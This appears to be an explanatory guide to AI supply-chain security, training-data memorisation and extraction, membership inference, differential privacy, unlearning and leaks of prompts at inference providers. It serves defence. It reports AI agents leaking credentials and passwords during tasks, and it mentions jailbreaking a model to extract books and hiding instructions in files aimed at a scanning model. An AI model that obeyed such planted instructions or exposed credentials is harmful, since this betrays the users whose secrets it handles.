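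A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI that list models, datasets, software and settings. The list is most useful when something goes wrong. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, an insurer with a current list could have searched it for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and found every affected system in minutes.

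The list can't reveal a backdoor that whoever compiled it didn't know about. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that the list doesn't record how someone made a change or whether anyone reviewed it. Some entries may also be guesses. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks each item as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers at least know which ones to check.

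### Scanning, signing and isolation compared

Researchers have measured scanning better than other vetting methods. Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. Two of the tools, PyTorch's weights-only loader and the team's own PickleBall, are restricted loaders, which run only functions on an approved list.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
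|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for banned functions | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for certain actions | 47.6% | 0% |
| Weights-only loader | Allows a short fixed list of functions | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Allows the functions that the model's own library needs | 0% | 20.2% |

The restricted loaders stopped every attack but also rejected many good models, so a developer in a hurry may turn the protection off. Some libraries already turn it off for their users.

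Percentages like these can hide files that a scanner never judged. For *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built 135 kinds of test file, and ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67. Every verdict was correct, but 48 of the 68 undecided kinds were malicious. The files were synthetic, so the share may differ in practice. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all 70 malicious kinds but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones.

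Scans take seconds, so most of the work is reviewing false alarms. Among the popular new models that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labelled 21 files "unsafe" and 2,998 of 8,859 "caution". The researchers inspected the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Their scanner, DITTO, uses a language model to judge what each suspicious function does. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. With a different language model, GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the malicious files. An attacker could also hide instructions to the language model in the file, a risk the team has tested only briefly.

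Signing files takes little effort and lets the buyer detect any later change to them. It also lets the buyer detect an impostor, if the buyer knows which identity to expect. It doesn't reveal faults that were already there when the publisher signed.

Isolation can limit the damage from an attack that nobody has recognised, but a short trial may not reveal the attack. The malware behind the fake OpenAI model checked for signs that it was in a virtual machine, where such trials are usually run. The script that fetched it also used a Windows-only command, so on a Linux test machine the script would have run but the command would have failed silently. ModelTracer's poor result shows that monitoring can also miss attacks, since it watched for only four kinds of system request and ignored file reads and writes.

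Permanent isolation gives stronger protection. If the computer that runs the model has no route to the internet and holds no passwords, malware on it has little to steal and no way to send data out. This takes engineering work, and the insurer can't fully isolate a connector whose job is to communicate. Postmark-mcp leaked messages by email, which it had permission to send, so only a check on the recipients would have caught it.

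### What only a shared body can provide

A single buyer can't make a public registry respond faster to malware. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and depends on outside researchers to report malicious ones. In the LiteLLM attack, the first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and staff acted on it 1 hour and 12 minutes later. PyPI now gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, and these reports can trigger an automatic quarantine. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, funds two of PyPI's security staff.

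Signing also needs shared infrastructure, because a public log is useful only if publishers and buyers use the same one. Signing matters more when a hub's defences fail, as Hugging Face's did in the July 2026 break-in, because buyers can use a publisher's signature to detect files that an intruder has altered on the hub.

A hub can scan each model once on behalf of everyone who downloads it. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025 and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Because the company flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose, many of these issues will be harmless, and someone still has to sort them from the dangerous ones.

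Skill marketplaces also need human reviewers. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills that flagged 620. Two researchers confirmed by hand that 400 of these were malicious. Of those 400, 262 were in three registries that claimed to have their own security checks.

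## Keeping personal data from leaking out of a trained model

When the insurer fine-tunes its claims assistant on past claims, the training data includes letters about people's injuries and debts, and the model can later output some of that text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation broadly: a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can work out from the model that it trained on that piece. In the worst cases, the model reproduces the text word for word.

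Memorisation is a by-product of training a model to predict the next token. The model can learn how a letter of complaint usually begins from thousands of examples, but a claimant's phone number follows no pattern, so the model can assign it a high probability only by encoding the number in its weights.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured what drives memorisation by training matched models with and without planted texts, including invented biographies. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the texts less than one trained on 100 billion. Models forgot texts planted only in the first quarter of training, and memorised texts planted only in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. When a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew the rest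 of the biography could pick out a missing detail almost every time. An attacker who had only the name did much worse.

Fine-tuning on claims letters combines several of these risks because the dataset is small, the developer often trains on it more than once, and it is the last data used in training.

### Extracting the training text

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and others first showed that a large language model can leak its training data. They recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, just by prompting it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) found that leakage grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. The same year, Milad Nasr and others got training text out of ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts.

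*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) measured how often a model reproduces real personal details from its training data. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, each containing an email address or phone number. He gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, the text just before the detail and sampled 32 continuations. The model produced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%), not counting any that it also produced after unrelated text. The rate was 35.8% for details in computer code and 12.1% for those in prose. A model with 410 million parameters had an overall rate of 5.6%.

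That attacker already has the surrounding text, but some attacks need much less. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports prompting the open model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an empty email header. Its replies contained, on average, 374 different addresses from its training data, which included emails from the energy company Enron.

Models leak far more personal data after they are fine-tuned on it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes an attack in which someone with a redacted copy of the training data uses the model to fill in the blanks. Fine-tuning LLaDA-8B on the Enron emails raised the share of exactly recovered email addresses from 1.4% to 40.5%, and of phone numbers from 0.3% to 28.9%. LLaDA is suited to this attack because it can fill gaps in the middle of a text.

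Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for memorised text, but the text stays in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four 2025 commercial models. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without one, and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most tests on other books recovered 10% or less. Famous books appear many times in training data, so these rates don't apply to one person's letter, but they do show that refusals are a weak barrier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) adds to this evidence. It found that fine-tuning a model on one author's work released memorised text by unrelated authors.

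### Working out whose records the model saw

The mere fact that a person's record was used to train a model can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set has learned that person's diagnosis.

Membership inference relies on the fact that training a model on a text makes the model assign that text a higher probability. A text can also be probable because it is simple, so stronger attacks compare the model with a reference model that never saw the text. Early tests of these attacks were often misleading. Many used old Wikipedia articles as members and new ones as non-members, and a classifier could tell the two apart from their wording without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by drawing both groups from the same shuffled training data, taking members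 from before a chosen point in training and non-members from after it. The table compares its results with those of two stronger attacks. Guessing would identify 1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Experiment | Model attacked | What the attacker has | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, pretraining data | The model, with six published attacks | 0.6% to 1.6% |
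| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, documents seen once late in training | A twin model trained without the documents | 3.8%, or 8.8% with a refined score |
| Ilić and colleagues | Seven fine-tuned models | The original model and full output scores from both | 37.5% |

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used a twin model that no real attacker would have, so their figure is close to an upper limit for detecting a single document seen once. They detected most members after the model had seen them four to eight times. Detecting training on a collection was far easier. With a close reference model, 13 pairs of documents, each a member and a similar non-member, gave an 80% chance of detection. A hospital could therefore show that a developer had used its archive even if no single record proved it.

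*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack that should worry the insurer. Suppose an attacker holds letters from 10,000 people, and the letters of 100 of them were in the fine-tuning data. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack finds about 38 of the 100 and wrongly names 99 others. At a 0.1% rate, it caught 17.1% of members, which here means 17 correct names and about 10 wrong ones. The insurer can block this version of the attack by returning only the model's text, without the scores.

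An audit has to test for both membership inference and extraction, because a text can be vulnerable to one and not the other. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained over 4,000 reference models for its attack. Of the 1,000 texts the attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

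### Inferring facts that no record states

A model can also help an attacker deduce a fact about someone that isn't written anywhere. In the usual test, the attacker gives a model a person's Reddit comments and asks for its three best guesses at a personal trait. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts this test.

The strongest result is that an LLM agent can often identify people from anonymized profiles. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with web search on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, after removing the names and links. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. People who link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are hiding.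 The agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although the researchers had to check those matches by hand.

Inference from the weights alone works less well so far. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs in their models' training data and tried to match each user with a description of that person. The models did little better than guessing when given a username. The best model did better when given a description, picking the right username out of ten 34% of the time when the chats were repeated 64 times in the training data.

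Protecting the training data would not have stopped the agent in the Hacker News test, which worked from public posts. An organisation that publishes "anonymised" free text should assume that a stranger can link some of it to named people for a few dollars per person.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only defence here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be the whole training procedure, D and D′ any two training sets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that could result. Training is differentially private if

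Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. A second number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit doesn't hold.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the training set included a certain claimant's letter. Ignoring δ, examining the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so even odds become at most e^ε to 1, a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table also shows an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion.

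| ε | Highest certainty from a 50% start | Highest certainty from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are limits on the best possible attack, and real attacks are usually much less successful. But at ε = 8, the guarantee alone provides very little protection.

Developers get the guarantee by changing how each training step works. In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of changes to the weights that would best improve predictions on the current examples. In private training, it calculates a separate gradient for each example and shrinks ("clips") any that exceeds a fixed size, which limits how much each example can change the weights. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit, and updates the weights with the average. A separate calculation tracks the total privacy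 loss across all steps. Large batches help because they spread the noise over more examples. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way from the start, used about 518,000 sequences of text per step for 100,000 steps.

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. VaultGemma has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a person's details appear in four sequences, the limit for that person is roughly ε = 8, the last row of the table. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applies the guarantee only to which of two answers an annotator preferred. A buyer should ask what counts as a record before asking about ε.

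### What private training costs

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some. However, the privacy protection made VaultGemma much weaker. On standard tests, it scored about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
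| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that differentially private models also state more falsehoods. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles on science topics and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On average, 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, a differentially private model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3.

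Private fine-tuning, the more likely choice for an insurer, reduced performance less. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles that included new AI topics. The share of correct claims about those topics was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable. In a separate test with invented facts, the much smaller GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

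Private fine-tuning can teach an insurer's assistant the tone and structure of a good reply, because thousands of letters share those patterns. It is a poor way to teach the details of a rare policy, which the assistant can look up in a document instead. It also does not protect people whose data was in the original model's pretraining text.

### Collecting less, removing duplicates and filtering outputs

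The simplest protection is to leave personal details out of the training data. The insurer can replace names, addresses and policy numbers with placeholders before fine-tuning, and keep the real records in a database that the assistant accesses when a staff member has permission to see them. Placeholders don't make the letters anonymous, as the interviews with scientists showed, but the model can't memorize information, such as a phone number, that was removed before training.

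Removing duplicate documents from the training data should reduce leakage, since repetition drives memorisation, but the gain may be small. Maricato compared two versions of Pythia-2.8B, one trained on the full Pile and one on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The first leaked details from 12.8% of the documents and the second from 14.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points, and the second model made about one and a half passes over its smaller dataset, which may have cancelled the benefit. Removing near-duplicate documents also leaves in place an email address that recurs across otherwise different documents.

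An output filter compares the model's replies with a list of sensitive strings and blocks any match. It catches exact copies, which is how memorised phone numbers usually appear. A user may get round it by asking for the digits as words or in reverse. The list also contains personal data that needs protection, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Operators can also easily change the randomness of the model's sampling, but this made little difference in Maricato's tests.

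### Training where the data sits

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their records. For example, a central server could send the model's current weights to ten insurers. Each insurer would compute an update from its own letters and send back only that update. The server would then average the ten updates and send out new weights.

The updates can reveal the letters. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker knows the model and sees one insurer's update. They start with random text, compute the update it would produce, and keep changing the text to bring that update closer to the real one. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) expresses this as finding the batch B that minimises D(∇L(B), ∇L(B\*)), where B\* is the real batch, ∇L is the gradient a batch produces, and D is a measure of distance. It reports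 that recent attacks recover the original text more accurately than earlier ones, sometimes almost perfectly.

Large batches and long texts make the attack harder. But *TIGER* (2026) warns that existing attacks may fail because of their own technical limits, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attackers have already extended the attack to large batches and to leaks that build up over many rounds.

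The insurers can use cryptography that shows the server only the sum of their updates, and can clip each update and add noise to it before sending it. The finished model can still memorise letters unless the noise is strong enough to give a differential privacy guarantee. Federated learning mainly lets each insurer keep its own raw records, which may matter a great deal to ten competitors.

### Does "forgotten" data come back?

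Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The reliable method is to retrain the model without that data. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the existing weights until the model no longer reproduces that data.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo approximate unlearning. Rounding each weight to 4 bits can erase the small adjustments that hid the text. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Models that had passed a deletion check at full precision produced the forgotten content again after 4-bit rounding, but not after 8-bit rounding. None of the seven methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding.

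A newer unlearning method is less easily undone by 4-bit rounding. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score for word-for-word recall of news articles by only 4.7 points, to 5.8. The score for recalling facts from the articles rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8, so the model had lost the wording more thoroughly than the content. Neither score rose on books.

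*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) adds two harder checks of unlearning. One is to train the model on related material and test whether the forgotten facts return, and the other is to search for them in the model's internal activity. Unlearning can also create a new leak. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how an attacker with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can compare them to find out what the owner removed. This is a serious problem for models with public weights, since nobody can recall the old copy.

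### When someone asks for erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. The insurer can delete a claimant's letter from its database in minutes. Whether it must also change its model depends largely on whether the weights count as personal data, and the authorities disagree on that.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data, so people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was stricter in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, through extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant, and it leaves regulators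 to judge each case. Regulators can order a developer that trained on data unlawfully to delete the dataset or even the model. The US Federal Trade Commission had already required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from its users' pictures in 2021.

A German court has since ruled in a copyright case, GEMA v. OpenAI, that a text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. Ahmed and colleagues note that the ruling is under appeal. It doesn't decide what data protection law requires, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that a model holds no data. The extraction rates above also count against that argument, because a developer would struggle to call the chance of extraction insignificant for a model that fills in 40% of redacted email addresses.

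The insurer can manage erasure requests if it plans ahead by keeping the original weights and a record of which letters went into fine-tuning. When requests arrive, it deletes the letters and blocks the claimants' details in the output filter. It then repeats the fine-tuning without those letters on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly. The developer of a large general model can't retrain from scratch for each request, so it has to rely on filters and approximate unlearning until its next model, and it should tell the person who made the request so plainly.

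### Choosing a protection

The choice depends on how much harm a leak would do and who can access the model. The table is a reasonable starting point, given the present evidence.

| Who can use the model | Ordinary personal data, such as work contact details | Sensitive data, such as health, debts or children's records |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who may already see the records | Remove duplicates and replace names and numbers with placeholders | The same, and keep the full records in a database with access controls |
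| The public, through a service | Add an output filter and withhold output scores | Leave the data out, or fine-tune with differential privacy counted per person |
| Anyone, because the weights are public | Leave out everything that identifies a person | Leave the data out; consider private training only if a low ε still gives a useful model |

An organisation should place its model in the table according to where the output goes as well as who types the prompts. Only staff use the insurer's assistant, but if it drafts letters to claimants, one person's details could end up in a letter to someone else. That puts the assistant in the second row, and in the right-hand column if the letters are medical.

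The insurer can then test its choice with planted records. Before fine-tuning, it writes several hundred letters from invented claimants with invented phone numbers. It adds half of them to the training data, some once and some several times, and holds back the rest. After fine-tuning, it prompts the model at least 32 times with the text before each number and counts how many numbers from each half the model reproduces. It should repeat the test after every retraining and on the compressed version that staff use. If the model reproduces none of 300 planted numbers, the true leak rate could still be about 1%, or 500 of 50,000 claimants.

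## Protecting what people send to AI services

Text that staff type into an AI service can leak even if no model trains on it, because several companies may handle it on the way to the model, and any of them may keep a copy. Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a web app and asks for a referral letter. Encryption hides the notes from outsiders in transit, but each company that handles the notes normally decrypts them to do its part of the job.

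### From the keyboard to deletion

The first risk is malware on the doctor's own computer. Malware that steals passwords also collects session tokens, the pieces of data that keep a user logged in. According to Okta's *signing in without actually signing in*, a thief can often reuse a token to enter an AI account without a password. Okta, which sells login software, studied 5,871 folders of stolen data that someone had released free on Telegram in August 2026.

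The app may also send more than the user typed. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file. The assistant then read all the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and exposed live passwords. Part of the evidence is the assistant's own description, so the details may not be exact.

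An eavesdropper on the network can't read an encrypted prompt but can see the size and timing of each packet. Chatbots usually send a reply a few tokens at a time, so the packet sizes follow the lengths of the words. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft used only packet sizes and timing to detect conversations about money laundering. They trained a classifier on recorded traffic from 28 models. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, the classifier found 5–20% of the target conversations for many of the models, with no false alarms. An internet provider or a government could use the same method to detect conversations about abortion or HIV. OpenAI, Microsoft and others have since added random padding to replies. McDonald and Bar Or found that padding makes the attack less accurate but doesn't stop it.

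An app's maker often relies on another company to run the model. It may send the prompt to an aggregator, which offers many models through one connection and forwards each request to an inference provider, whose servers run the model. Some aggregators and marketplaces pass requests to other resellers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that every company in this chain can see the entire prompt and response. The user may never have heard of most of them. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI, an inference provider, exposed some conversations between users and the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app.

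The provider may then log the prompt to investigate faults or catch abuse. Engineers can copy logged prompts for other purposes. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, describes how such copying led to a leak at Together AI, another provider. The company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July 2026, and stored them in a private repository. One of its coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code, and an intruder downloaded the samples.

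Staff and contractors also read some conversations to check for abuse or judge the quality of answers. In 2025, Google's privacy notice for its Gemini apps allowed the company to keep reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Deleted prompts may also remain in backups for some weeks.

A court can stop a provider from deleting user data. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to delete. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which the provider doesn't routinely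 store prompts or replies after processing them.

### The Dragos experiment

Customers usually cannot check whether a provider keeps its promises about data. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found a partial way to do so. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company planted traceable secrets, called canary tokens, in two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake credentials, including keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that these keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded every attempt to use them. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any use of it meant someone or something had read that prompt.

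Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took about 200 AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker took every request sent in those periods, tested some keys within hours, and tried to create new AWS users to keep access. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag, but Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

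Other people read prompts without breaking in. Sellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price, then logged and kept what customers sent. One seller, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into Dragos's test servers. A different company's router had sent one of the planted keys to the marketplace, where it forwarded some of its traffic without telling customers.

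Dragos also found that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai.

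The planted keys give stronger evidence than the links. A thief who tries a key must have read the prompt and wants to use the key, but the attempt doesn't reveal how the thief got the prompt. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived, but KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. The cause was different in the Together AI leak, where the intruder downloaded samples that included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Those samples leaked from a test archive, not from live traffic.

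An opened link could have an innocent explanation. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, stated on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. It has switched this off for the routes it has confirmed, and found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone had disclosed prompts to third parties. Dragos's experiment can't distinguish a scanner like this from a system that collects training data. The Feishu incident shows that people, not only software, had access to the link weeks later. The Hacker News takes it as proof that someone had a stored copy of the full prompt, though a log containing only links would also explain it. Even so, a customer paying for zero retention would not expect the provider to keep a private link for 24 days.

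The experiment also doesn't measure how common theft is. A provider where nothing happened may still have leaked, because a thief who reads prompts without using the keys leaves no trace. Dragos sells threat detection and incident response, so it gains from alarming results, but other companies have confirmed parts of its account. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company, a large aggregator, had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which offers one model from one provider. It removed some of the endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of leaks. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenRouter's three providers are the three that Dragos found.

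### Confidential computing and attestation

A zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract depends on the provider keeping its promise not to store prompts. Confidential computing is meant to make the provider unable to read them, by processing them inside hardware that keeps the machine's operator out.

1. The server's processor starts a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays in the chip. The operator's other software can see only scrambled data.
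2. The processor computes a hash of the software that it loads into this protected machine.
3. The software inside creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. The clinic's program sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report, called an attestation, that contains the number, the hash and the public key.
5. The clinic's program checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the number is the one it sent, which rules out an old report. It then compares the hash with the published hash of software that outside experts have examined.
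6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the notes with the public key. Only the software inside the protected machine can decrypt them.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU has to produce its own attestation and encrypt its traffic with the main processor. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 GPU, Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, found that these protections made most typical queries take less than 7% longer and barely slowed large models.

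The clinic still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside. Attestation identifies that software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved version writes prompts to a log, its hash will still match the expected value.

The software that runs a confidential AI service may also contain a flaw that exposes users' requests. On 8 November 2026, an intruder broke into a server at NEAR AI, a provider of confidential inference, through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The intruder also downloaded chat histories from 18 agents that NEAR AI was running outside the protected hardware. A buyer should therefore ask which parts of a confidential service run inside the protected hardware.

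Someone with physical access to the server can attack the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory and the rest of the computer. The Battering RAM board cost about $50, but it worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked with the current type, DDR5, and cost less than $1,000.

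TEE.fail exploited a shortcut in the memory encryption. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so an attacker who records the values can tell when data repeats. TEE.fail used these patterns to recover the secret key with which Intel's chips sign attestations. Anyone with that key can forge a report for a machine that has no protection, and the report will pass the customer's checks. TEE.fail also bypassed the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, because it depends on the main processor. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these products.

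In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, a software-only attack that the operator of an AMD server could use to break into protected machines. AMD issued a fix, and customers can reject servers whose attestation shows old firmware.

Confidential computing therefore protects well against a remote intruder or a curious employee, but poorly against an operator who is willing to open the server's case. Customers should find out who owns the building where the hardware is kept, because a large cloud company's guarded data centre is much safer than a stranger's home.

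### Other ways to keep a prompt private

Running a model on one's own computer keeps prompts off other companies' servers. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp can do this with open models, though Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends prompts out. The owner then has to secure the machine. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, only 2% of them with a basic login check. Mysterium VPN sells privacy software, and some of those endpoints may have had other protections, but someone who installs a model without securing it can expose it to anyone on the internet.

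Redaction with placeholders works on prompts as it does on training data, and a program can put the real details back into the reply. Redaction will miss some names and numbers, and the remaining text may still identify the patient, as in the Hacker News test.

Cryptography can also let servers compute on data they can't read. In one version, the customer splits each number in the prompt into random-looking shares and sends them to three companies, which run the model together. No company learns the prompt unless it colludes with another. Dong, Lu and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model this way in *PUMA* (2023), at about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take about 17 hours. Later systems are faster but still a poor fit for drafting letters with a large model.

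| Protection | Who may still read the prompt | Cost and speed | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention contract | The provider, any reseller, and an intruder at either | No delay; often only for business customers | Another system keeps a copy |
| Redaction | Everyone on the route, without the removed details | Cheap and fast | It misses a name, or the story identifies the person |
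| Confidential computing | The software inside, and whoever breaks into it | Under 7% slower in most cases; fewer models to choose from | A software flaw or a physical attack |
| Local model | The owner's staff, and an intruder on the owner's network | From several thousand dollars, plus upkeep; usually weaker models | Nobody secures or updates the machine |
| Computing on encrypted data | Nobody, unless the companies collude | Minutes per token in the 2023 test | Too slow to use |

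### A clinic with 200 notes a day

Suppose the clinic wants a model to turn 200 consultation notes a day into referral letters. It can rule out marketplaces and resellers, because it could never find out who had read the notes. That leaves a local model or a direct contract with one provider.

Dragos considers self-hosting worthwhile only for the most sensitive work. Patient notes fall into that category. The cheapest complete machine on its list, Nvidia's DGX Spark, costs $6,950. If it processes 50,000 notes a year for three years, that is less than 5 cents a note, excluding electricity and staff time. Speed matters little, because even at a minute per note, the machine would finish the day's work in under three and a half hours.

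The quality of the letters matters more, so the clinic should test it by having both a local model and a leading commercial one draft letters from 100 old notes. Its doctors should then mark the errors without knowing which model wrote each letter. If the local drafts are good enough, and a named person will install updates and keep the machine off the public internet, the clinic should choose the local model.

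If either condition fails, a badly maintained server could be worse than a good provider. The clinic should then sign directly with the company that runs the model, under a contract that meets health privacy law and includes zero retention. It should prefer a confidential service in a known data centre if one offers a suitable model. It should also redact the notes, but not rely too heavily on redaction. If each note contains ten identifying details and the redaction program catches 98% of them, 40 details will still leave the clinic every day.

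### Planting traceable records

The clinic can copy Dragos's method on a small scale. It invents patient records, each with an email address and phone number that appear nowhere else, a link to a web address the clinic controls, and a key to an empty cloud account. The key will attract a thief who searches prompts for passwords, while the email address and phone number may catch one who wants to defraud or blackmail patients. The clinic keeps a private list of when it sent each record, to which provider and with which privacy settings.

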